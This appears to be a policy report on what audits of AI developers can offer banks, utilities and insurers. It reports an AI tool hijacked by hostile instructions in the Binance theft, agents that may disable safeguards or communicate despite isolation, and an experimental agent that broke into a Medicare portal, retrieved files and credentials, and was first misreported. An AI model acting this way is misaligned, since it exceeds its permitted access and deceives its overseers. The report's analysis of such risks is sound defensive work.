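In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that hijacking the tool was the only new part of the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI.

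If a tool like this runs on another company's model, an audit of the developer could examine how well the model resists hostile instructions, whether the developer looks for signs of hijacked customer accounts, and how quickly it warns customers about new kinds of attack. These controls are useful, but a patient attacker can get past a model that is only fairly resistant. If each hostile message had a 1 in 100 chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 500 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

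The exchange is responsible for most of the other relevant controls. It decides which systems an AI tool can reach, who can give the tool instructions and who must approve large transfers. It also trains its staff to deal with strangers who offer or seek jobs. A developer's auditor would not normally examine these controls.

An exchange's own controls can do much to limit theft. If an exchange allowed no more than $50 million an hour to leave for unfamiliar addresses, thieves would need 126 hours, or more than five days, to take $6.3 billion that way. The limit would help only if the thieves could not disable it, and it might sometimes delay honest customers. But it would work against a corrupt employee or a stolen password as well as a hijacked AI tool, whereas a better model would help only against the hijacked tool.

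The theft therefore gives little reason to rely on developer audits to protect money, but it does support independent assessments of AI tools that can access that money.

### When many banks rely on the same model

Supervisors worry about many firms depending on the same few suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, warned in November 2024 that AI could increase this dependence and make firms behave more alike. The Bank of England said in April 2025 that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In the Cambridge survey, 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, which makes these warnings more credible, although the survey does not show how many firms used the models for important decisions.

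Older technology already causes some of these problems. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that EU regulators traced a third of the technology failures in their first annual report to outside suppliers. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) describes regulators' concern that clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, depend too heavily on a few cloud companies.

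A shared model could also shut people out of credit. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject only 1 reliable borrower in 1,000. If they use the same model and make the same mistakes, all three will reject 1 in 10, although each lender's accuracy is the same in both cases. Insurers face a related problem when one fault could produce many claims at once.

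Audits could reduce or increase the risk from this concentration. A good audit makes a serious fault less likely, but a favourable report could persuade more banks to choose the same developer. If an audit halved the chance of a fault while the number of banks using the model tripled, the expected number of affected banks would rise by half. Supervisors would need to track how many firms depend on each model, because neither a bank nor the developer's auditor can see the whole market.

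A bank can reduce its dependence on one model by keeping a second ready. It should test the replacement on real work, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another. If both models come from the same developer or run in the same data centre, one failure could stop both.

### What a bank could ask for

The table lists the main evidence for the three uses.

| Evidence | Source | Most important for |
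|---|---|---|
| The exact model version, its recent changes and how much notice customers received | Developer, checked by its auditor | All three uses |
| Who can read the bank's data, how long the developer keeps it and whether it trains on it | Developer audit, backed by the contract | All three uses |
| When the model's training data ends | Developer, checked by its auditor | Credit decisions |
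| Protection against theft and tampering, and the developer's record of incidents | Developer audit or pooled audit | Credit decisions and payments |
| The right to inspect the developer, join a pooled audit and request a wider scope | Contract, including the cloud company's contract with the developer | Any critical function |
| Accuracy on the bank's own recent cases | Bank's testing, reviewed by independent validators | All three uses |
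| Explanations that hold up when the bank changes the file | Bank's testing | Credit decisions |
| Results of discrimination tests, and outcomes for real applicants | Bank's testing and monitoring | Credit decisions |
| Resistance to hostile instructions | Developer audit, plus attacks on the bank's own installation | Payments |
| Caps and approvals that the agent cannot change | Independent assessment of the bank's system | Payments |
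| Complete logs, and a successful drill in stopping the agent and recovering money | Bank's records and internal audit | Payments |
| A successful switch to another model or to manual work | Bank's testing | Any critical function |
| How many other financial firms depend on the same model | Supervisors | Credit decisions and payments |

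## The evidence critical infrastructure would need

A bank can sometimes recover a payment that an AI agent should not have made, but a water company cannot take back contaminated water once people have drunk it. Companies that run power, water and transport systems or nuclear plants therefore need stronger evidence than a bank does before they let AI control equipment. They also use AI for paperwork, which requires much less evidence.

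### From office work to direct control

Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment operational technology. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance divides a plant into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom to business networks at the top. Predictive models that do one job, such as spotting a failing pump, typically work in the lower levels, and large language models in the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

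Suppose a water company wants to use a frontier model at a treatment works that adds chlorine to drinking water. The table shows how the evidence the company needs grows as the model's role expands.

| Use | Example | What an error could do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Searching manuals and drafting reports | Produce a wrong document or leak plant diagrams | How the developer handles and protects data, and a local trial |
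| Advice to operators | Recommending a chlorine dose | Lead an operator to choose a harmful dose | All of the above, plus error rates on the plant's own records and evidence that operators catch mistakes |
| Direct control | Setting the dose | Contaminate the water before anyone notices | All of the above, plus a proven safeguard that works whatever the AI does |

Even using an AI tool for office work carries some risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to attackers for a long time, so the company should know where the developer stores them. The tool's role can also expand unnoticed, as with the bank's staff assistant. For example, a technician might ask it which valve to close and then follow its answer.

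When software advises operators, false alarms can be as much of a problem as missed faults. Suppose software checks 100 pumps every day, and each pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a fault that day. If the software detects 90 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy pumps, it will raise about 33 true alarms and 365 false ones in a year. Operators who find that 11 out of 12 alarms are false may start ignoring all of them. The company can discover this problem only by testing the software on its own pumps.

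Operators may also trust the AI's good advice so much that they forget how to run the plant without it. The agencies recommend maintaining manual skills and teaching staff to check the AI against other sensors or their own observations.

Where AI directly controls equipment, the agencies recommend limiting what it can do without a human in the loop. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Human approval is practical for filling a reservoir, which takes hours, but too slow for protecting a power line, where equipment has to disconnect a fault in a fraction of a second.

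### How safety engineers set targets

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its main general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and several industries have their own versions.

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. At the treatment works, they would ask what could cause a dangerous chlorine level, how often that might happen and how many people it could hurt. If the risk is too high, they specify a safety function to reduce it, such as closing the outlet when chlorine passes a set limit. They then give the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove.

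Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, meaning that it does not protect people when it should. The table shows the limits for functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year. For functions needed less often, the standard instead limits the chance of failure on each use.

| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed to show this | Time for one unit |
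|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

The limit covers the whole function, so engineers add up the failure rates of all the parts, according to the industrial equipment maker Schneider Electric. To meet SIL 2, if a sensor and a valve together fail dangerously 7 times in 10 million hours, the controller between them can fail dangerously no more than about 3 times in that period. If the controller were a frontier model with an unknown failure rate, engineers could not calculate the total.

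Failure rates suit parts that wear out, which software does not. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore relies on a controlled development process for software. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each part of the design to a requirement, test the software and have someone independent assess the work. Higher safety integrity levels call for stricter methods.

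A frontier model does not fit this process well, because its behaviour comes mostly from training and nobody has specified how it should respond to every input. An auditor can judge how carefully the developer trained and tested the model, but cannot trace every answer the model gives to a written requirement.

### Why testing cannot show that failures are rare enough

The last two columns of the table apply the 3/*n* rule from the discharge example to hours instead of drafts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, the water company would need about 3 million hours of operation without one, or roughly 340 years for a single unit.

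This problem is much older than frontier AI. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish that aircraft software meets its required failure rates. Running several separately written programs side by side would not solve the problem, because nobody could show that the programs fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

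A thousand identical treatment works could together reach 3 million hours in about four months, provided they all ran the same version in similar conditions and their operators noticed every dangerous failure. But a quarterly update would arrive before they finished, as with the hospitals pooling their drafts.

Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, suggests testing rare but harmful events more often than they occur. Suppose that an AI system can fail dangerously only during storms, which take up 1 per cent of the year. Then 30,000 hours of simulated storms without a dangerous failure would show a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 10,000 storm hours, or 1 in a million hours overall. This result depends on the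 assumption that calm weather is safe, for which the company would need other evidence. The simulated storms would also have to resemble real ones.

### Putting a safeguard around the AI

The usual answer is to design the plant so that its safety does not depend on the AI. At the treatment works, the AI could choose the chlorine dose while a separate device, with its own sensor, closed the outlet if the chlorine level became too high or too low. The device has one simple job, so engineers can specify it fully, test it thoroughly and give it a SIL. If the AI chose ten times the right dose, the device should still protect customers. Engineers sometimes call this design a safety cage, according to the technical report.

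The AI's behaviour still matters, because every dangerous request gives the device another chance to fail. Suppose the device fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and its failures are independent. If the AI causes a dangerous chlorine level once a year, contaminated water will reach customers about once in 1,000 years. If an update makes the AI do this every day, that rises to about once every 2.7 years. The company should therefore record how often the device acts and investigate any increase.

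A safeguard also needs a safe state to put the plant in. Closing the outlet protects people for a few hours, but a town can't go without water for long. A safe state is harder to find for a power grid, because a blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating. Some systems also respond slowly, so a safeguard that acts only once the danger has arrived may be too late.

Tight limits can remove the reason for using AI. If the AI saves money by keeping chlorine close to the minimum, a cautious safeguard may keep interrupting it. The technical report notes that very simple limits can leave an AI controller behaving much like the limiter. An operator might then do better with a conventional controller, which is cheaper to check.

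No developer audit can prove that the model almost never makes a dangerous mistake, but the water company doesn't need that proof if it has a good safeguard. The auditor can check simpler things, such as which version of the model the company receives and whether the developer warns customers about changes that might trigger the safeguard more often.

The auditor should also report whether the model tries to get around restrictions. An AI agent might look for a way to switch off a safeguard that stopped it from finishing a task, which a conventional controller would not do. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other, so a software barrier may not be enough. It is safest to have no connection through which the AI could reach the safeguard's settings.

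### What standards and regulators allow

The joint principles from CISA and its partners are advice, so operators don't have to follow them. International standards have more influence on what engineers will approve, but they are only beginning to cover AI.

The 2024 technical report sorts uses of AI by how much they affect a safety function. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the system has to act. At level D, it is separated from the safety system well enough to have no effect on it. The AI that sets the chlorine dose would probably be at level C, and one that drafts reports at level D.

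The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover class I, while class II needs extra methods. According to the report, class III has no known adequate methods, and deep learning models are more likely to fall into class II or III than class I. A general-purpose frontier model seems a strong candidate for class III.

In that case, the report offers a recognised route only at level D. The water company might reach that level by designing the safeguard to meet its target even if the AI constantly requested a dangerous dose. This would cost more than assuming that the AI usually behaves well, but the company would no longer need to prove that assumption.

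The new edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), will keep this distinction. It will replace the 2010 edition, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. BSI, Britain's standards body, published a draft scope under the same title. The draft covers class I software, covers class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not cover class III. The new edition also introduces requirements for how independent the people who check safety work must be. Safety engineers have long accepted the principle of independent checking behind frontier audits, even if they could not accept a frontier audit in place of their own assessment.

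That other document is still in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, describes the document's first part as requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safeguards around AI. The third part, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the requirements are final, an operator that wants AI inside a safety function has to develop much of the argument for it without a standard to follow.

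Nuclear regulators also consider how much control the AI has. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI strategic plan ranks uses by autonomy, from software that helps a person decide to machines that decide without human intervention. A joint paper published by the American, British and Canadian regulators in September 2024 considers both the AI's autonomy and the consequences if it fails. Neither document is a licence to use AI, and a plant must still meet the ordinary safety requirements.

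Early uses of generative AI in nuclear plants have been at the low end of this scale. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use generative AI to search technical documents. If a tool like this relies on an outside developer's service, an audit of the developer could help, mainly by checking how it protects information. The audit would contribute much less to a case for letting AI control a reactor.

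### Tampering, updates and lost connections

IEC 61508 mostly concerns accidents. It requires engineers to consider attacks in the hazard analysis but leaves most of the details to separate security standards. Operators also need separate evidence about attacks, because attackers will try to cause dangerous failures that would rarely happen by chance.

A developer audit would add most by checking protection against theft and tampering. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could study the copy in private until they found an input that produced dangerous advice. Tampering could be worse, because the developer would deliver the altered model to all its customers. If hundreds of utilities used it, the damage could exceed what insurers can pay and leave governments to cover the rest.

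A remote update can cause widespread failures even when there is no attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Plant engineers normally try changes on test equipment first, but they can't do this if the developer replaces a model in the cloud without asking. The contract should therefore let the operator stay on the old version while testing the new one, but only for a limited time, because the update may fix a security weakness.

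A model in the cloud may also be unavailable when the operator most needs it. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is offline for nearly nine hours a year. A storm that damages power lines may cut internet connections too. The developer's data centre also needs electricity, so a power company should not depend on the model to restart the grid after a blackout. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest asking whether a product can run on site or without a continuous connection.

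Running a downloadable model on site removes the dependence on a connection and prevents surprise updates. The operator can also compare digital fingerprints to check that its model file is the one the auditor examined. But the operator then has to protect the model, and the developer cannot watch for misuse.

If the model runs in the cloud, the agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI lasting access back in. With a strictly one-way connection, the model can give advice but can't operate a valve. Someone who hijacked the model would still have to persuade a human operator to do the damage.

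### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

A frontier model can also endanger an organisation that has never bought it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the breach was reported only after a delay. The portal did not control any equipment, and the direct harm seems to have been small. But a similar breach and delay at a water company could be dangerous.

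*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of a portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

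Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to 19 June. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's security team reviewed past training and evaluation runs, and it had documented the break-in by 12 August. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the breached portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff took nearly 36 hours to notice it. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

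The first notice was also wrong about credentials, which include passwords and access keys. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A water company that relied on the first notice might have left stolen passwords in use, so operators need prompt corrections as well as a prompt warning.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have responded better. It has since added network restrictions and monitoring to its research systems. These measures could prevent some future breaches, but outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

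Services Australia also had weaknesses. According to OpenAI, the portal could carry out instructions from someone without a private account or password, so a criminal might have found the same way in. An operator's first defence is still its own security, including a contact address that someone monitors day and night.

A contract would not have solved the notice problem, because the breach could harm Services Australia even if it wasn't a customer. Incident-reporting laws may not solve it either. This breach might not count as a critical incident under California's SB 53, and a report to California might not reach an Australian agency.

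An auditor could check how quickly the developer detected each past incident, how quickly it then warned the people affected, and whether the warning was accurate. The auditor could also have an agent attack a decoy website, then time how long the developer takes to notice. An audit limited to public products would have missed the model that entered the Medicare portal. Brundage and colleagues recommend a new review after a serious incident.

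### What an operator could ask for

The table lists the main evidence by source. An operator that uses AI only for office work needs the first four items, while one that lets AI control equipment needs them all.

| Evidence | Source | Most important for |
|---|---|---|
| The model version, where it runs, and any AI built into purchased equipment | Equipment vendor, with confirmation from the developer's auditor | All uses |
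| Who can read plant data, and whether the developer trains on it | Developer audit, backed by a contract | All uses |
| Protection of the model and its updates against theft and tampering | Developer audit | All uses |
| How quickly and accurately the developer has reported past incidents, including to organisations that were not customers | Developer audit | All uses |
| Notice when the vendor learns that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action | Contract, with the record checked by an auditor | Advice and control |
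| The right to delay updates and switch AI features off | Contract, tested by the operator | Advice and control |
| Missed faults and false alarms on the plant's own records | Operator's testing | Advice |
| A successful drill in running the plant without the AI or the internet | Operator's records | Advice and control |
| Whether the model tries to get around restrictions | Developer audit, plus tests on the operator's own installation | Control |
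| A hazard analysis, and a SIL for each safeguard that needs one | Operator's engineers and an independent safety assessor | Control |
| Proof that the AI cannot change or disable a safeguard | Independent assessment of the plant | Control |
| How often each safeguard acts, before and after every update | Operator's monitoring | Control |
| How many other operators depend on the same model | Regulators | Advice and control |

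## Insurance and legal liability

A hospital or bank that tests an AI system thoroughly still runs some risk of an expensive failure. Insurance could let it replace that uncertain loss with a known yearly premium. Many businesses also refuse to deal with suppliers that lack insurance. American insurers are preparing to exclude AI from standard policies, and supporters of audits hope that better evidence from audits would persuade insurers to cover it.

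### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Most current business insurance policies were written before generative AI was widespread and do not mention it, so they generally cover it by default. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, has since published optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusion for commercial general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people and damage to their property, took effect on 1 January 2026.

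More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 80 per cent figure, which The Information reported on 23 April, counts requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, so it does not mean that 80 per cent of businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

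Some of the exclusions are broad. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley bars cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a hospital could lose cover for a surgeon's mistake because the patient's lawyer wrongly blamed an AI tool.

CSIS also illustrates the insurers' retreat with a table of 14 AI-related harms and eight kinds of policy, in which about 80 per cent of the combinations are excluded. The table is weak evidence of a retreat because the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, adapted it from a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon, which predates the new exclusions. Many of the combinations would also be unusual cover even if AI were not involved. For example, a policy against employees' lawsuits would not normally cover patent infringement.

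Deployers can't expect to recover much from developers either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. Suppose a bank pays a developer $2 million a year and a fault in the model costs the bank $30 million. The bank could recover at most $2 million, and if its own insurance policy excludes AI, it would bear the other $28 million. The main exception is intellectual property claims against customers, which several large developers promise to cover.

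CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. This is a version of premise 1, that doubt holds back worthwhile uses, and there is still little evidence for it. Insurance was not among the main obstacles in the surveys of hospitals and banks, although those surveys came too early to show much effect from the exclusions. Many firms may not have noticed the problem yet. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 business insurance customers in six countries, more than 60 per cent of the medium and large firms believed their existing insurance covered generative AI.

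Over 90 per cent of the firms said they would value such cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. The Geneva Association itself calls this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advises caution. In the same report, Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine observes that some firms may avoid high-risk uses even when insurance is available, because they would rather see what their peers do first.

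The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. A few insurers now offer explicit AI cover, but CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

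### Why generative AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. In October 2025, the Geneva Association applied them to generative AI. The table gives the Association's main concern under each criterion and what an audit of the frontier developer could add.

| Criterion | Concern about generative AI | What a developer audit could add |
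|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures happen by chance | Some evidence about known faults |
| Maximum possible loss | One fault could disrupt many services at once | A lower chance of the loss, but rarely a smaller loss |
| Average loss | Misinformation, lawsuits and fines can be very expensive | Very little |
| Loss frequency | There are few past losses to learn from | More complete incident records |
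| Information asymmetry | Insurers cannot easily verify the risks or how customers manage them | A lot about the developer, little about the customer |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, which small firms may not be able to afford | Lower prices, if the audit reduces uncertainty |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers hesitate to promise large payments | Little, because limits depend mostly on the worst case |
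| Consistency with public policy | Society may not want insurance to cover harmful or biased content | Nothing |
| Legal permissibility | Laws on copyright, liability and AI are still changing | Nothing |

The Geneva Association (2026) rates maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the most serious problems. CSIS replaces average loss with loss frequency in one of its lists. The Geneva Association acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and expects enough losses in the medium term to estimate how often they occur.

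Average loss is hard to estimate partly because similar failures can have very different costs. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's false advice with a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI-written search summaries. An audit might show that a model often makes false statements, but the cost of each one depends on who relies on it.

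### What an audit could tell an insurer

Audits are most useful to insurers when they supply information about customers that insurers would otherwise lack. An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones risks adverse selection. It also faces moral hazard, since customers may take less care once they are insured. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers could require model audits, third-party certificates and incident reports as conditions of cover.

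However, much of the information insurers lack is about the deployer. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, the market's trade association found that insurers often do not know whether a customer uses AI. An insurer that covers a hospital's AI discharge assistant would want to know whether nurses still read its drafts, which only a deployment assessment could show.

Munich Re already insures AI systems by agreeing an error rate with the customer for one system in one use, and it pays if the system exceeds that rate. The insurer doesn't have to judge the whole developer, but somebody has to measure the error rate again whenever the model changes.

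A developer audit would help insurers more with customers who use a model they did not build. The insurer AXA XL has offered cover for generative AI since October 2024, but mainly to companies that develop and deploy their own models. It may not cover a business that uses ChatGPT. According to CSIS, this is because an insurer can inspect the training data and testing of a customer that built its own model, but a customer that uses another company's model cannot supply that evidence. An auditor with access to the developer could supply some of it.

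Audits could also help insurers judge models they cannot test themselves. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, so insurers cannot easily tell how much it might increase cyberattacks. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An auditor could test the model and share the findings with insurers in confidence.

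To price policies using those findings, insurers would also need records of losses. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily in return for confidentiality and some legal protection, but the law would require them to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. Auditors could check whether a developer had left any incidents out of its reports.

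### When one fault reaches every policyholder

Maximum possible loss is a much harder problem to fix. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total loss is $10 million (1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million), whether or not the failures are connected.

If the failures are independent, the total will usually be close to $10 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is

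√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3 million.

Now suppose that all 1,000 deployers use the same model and any serious fault affects all of them. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation becomes

√(0.01 × 0.99) × $1 billion ≈ $99 million.

If failures were independent, $20 million would pay all the claims in more than 99.8 per cent of years, but it would pay only 2 per cent of the claims if a shared fault occurred.

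An audit that halved the chance of a fault would cut the expected loss to $5 million, but the worst case would still be $1 billion, so the premium might fall only slightly. Suppose the insurer sets aside enough money for the worst case, and its investors want an extra 8 per cent a year for putting that money at risk. Setting aside $1 billion then adds $80,000 a year to each deployer's premium, on top of $10,000 for expected losses. The audit would cut the premium from $90,000 to $85,000, a fall of less than 6 per cent. If the failures were independent, the premium would be about $11,600, and the same audit would nearly halve it.

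Real insurers can back several unrelated risks with the same money, since a model fault and a hurricane are unlikely to happen in the same year. That would make AI cover cheaper than in this example. Some AI failures also affect only one deployer, such as a hospital whose medication list updates late. But even a small shared risk is enough to account for most of the variation in total losses. If only a tenth of each deployer's 1 per cent risk came from a shared fault, the standard deviation would still be about $32 million, ten times what it would be if all the failures were independent.

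An audit could reduce the worst case if it checked how the developer releases updates. If the developer gave each update to 5 per cent of customers a week before the rest, a fault that became obvious within that week would cost 50 deployers $50 million in total, instead of costing 1,000 deployers $1 billion. Staged releases would not help with a fault that stays hidden for months, or with stolen credentials that let an attacker reach every customer at once.

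### Government backstops

For risks too large for private insurers, CSIS proposes a backstop, in which the government promises to pay losses above some limit. The United States created backstops for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. Britain created one for terrorism in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove insurers out of the market.

CSIS prefers the nuclear model because the industry pays before the government does. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, and the government is responsible for losses beyond both. A July 2026 report by 37 authors, including employees of insurers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the fund held $20 billion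 and a fault caused $60 billion in losses, the government would be responsible for the remaining $39.5 billion.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits, as CSIS acknowledges. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, so it is easy to tell when one has had an accident. An AI fault might appear as thousands of separate mistakes at hospitals, banks and shops, and lawyers could argue for years about which to count. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses.

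A backstop can also make developers less careful, because taxpayers bear the largest losses. The July report warns that the terrorism backstop has worked as a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness. A government could reduce this risk by covering only developers that pass regular audits and charging weaker ones more. The audits would then need to be strict, because wrongly passing a weak developer would put public money at risk.

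CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for better incident data before setting its size. Fathom, a nonprofit that donates to AVERI, funded the CSIS report and developed the system of licensed verifiers that the report recommends. Fathom's involvement is a reason to look elsewhere for evidence that verification would make AI easier to insure, but it does not undermine the case for a backstop.

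### A certificate that leads to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), another AVERI donor, already makes certification a condition of insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Third parties evaluate certified agents every quarter. After certification, a customer can buy up to $50 million of insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

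Quarterly evaluation suits products that change often, although an agent could change the day after its evaluation. The certificate covers the agent, not the company that trained its underlying model.

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership could make AIUC's certificates much more common. The two organisations describe the certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI.

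The AICPA is also responsible for SOC 2, a report that many businesses ask for before trusting a technology supplier with their data. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant checks the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over other areas such as privacy and availability. One version describes the controls on a single date, while a stronger version tests whether they worked over several months. A SOC 2 report might show that only authorised staff can change an AI agent's instructions, but it would not normally show whether the agent follows them. An AIUC-1 certificate would give a buyer some evidence about the agent's behaviour as well.

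CSIS presents AIUC-1 as proof that businesses will pay for verification if it helps them get insurance, but gives no figures on whether certified companies suffer fewer losses. Good evidence could take years to gather. If certification cut the yearly chance of a major loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 certified companies and 4,700 similar uncertified ones for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

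The history of cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that insurers will insist on strict AI audits. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have financed criminals by reimbursing ransoms. An insurer that demands strict audits of AI may likewise lose customers to a rival that demands less.

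### Whether an audit shows reasonable care

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant did not take reasonable care. If a hospital had obtained a favourable audit of a developer before using its model, the audit would be useful evidence in the hospital's defence, though it would not settle the case.

American courts generally treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. The classic case concerns two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather warnings, but most tug owners did not supply them. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the tugs responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer could meet every published standard and still be negligent if the standards left out an obvious and cheap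 safeguard. Complying with safety laws is usually not a complete defence either.

The court would also ask what the audit covered. If the hospital's assistant had told a patient to take two blood thinners because of a delay in the medication list, a favourable audit of the developer would be almost irrelevant. Evidence that the hospital had tested the assistant on its own records and trained nurses to check the drafts would help the hospital more.

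PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a lawsuit that includes both negligence and strict liability claims. An audit could help OpenAI answer the negligence claim but do little against the strict liability claim, because a company can be strictly liable for a dangerously defective product however careful it was.

Some states want to give independent checks more legal weight. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a pilot that starts in July 2027, and courts will have to give their findings a defined weight as evidence. An Ohio bill goes further by having courts presume that a company is not liable for the kinds of harm covered by a licensed organisation's verification of its system. The person suing could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional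 misconduct, misled the verifier, or hid a serious risk discovered later. The bill was still in committee in early August.

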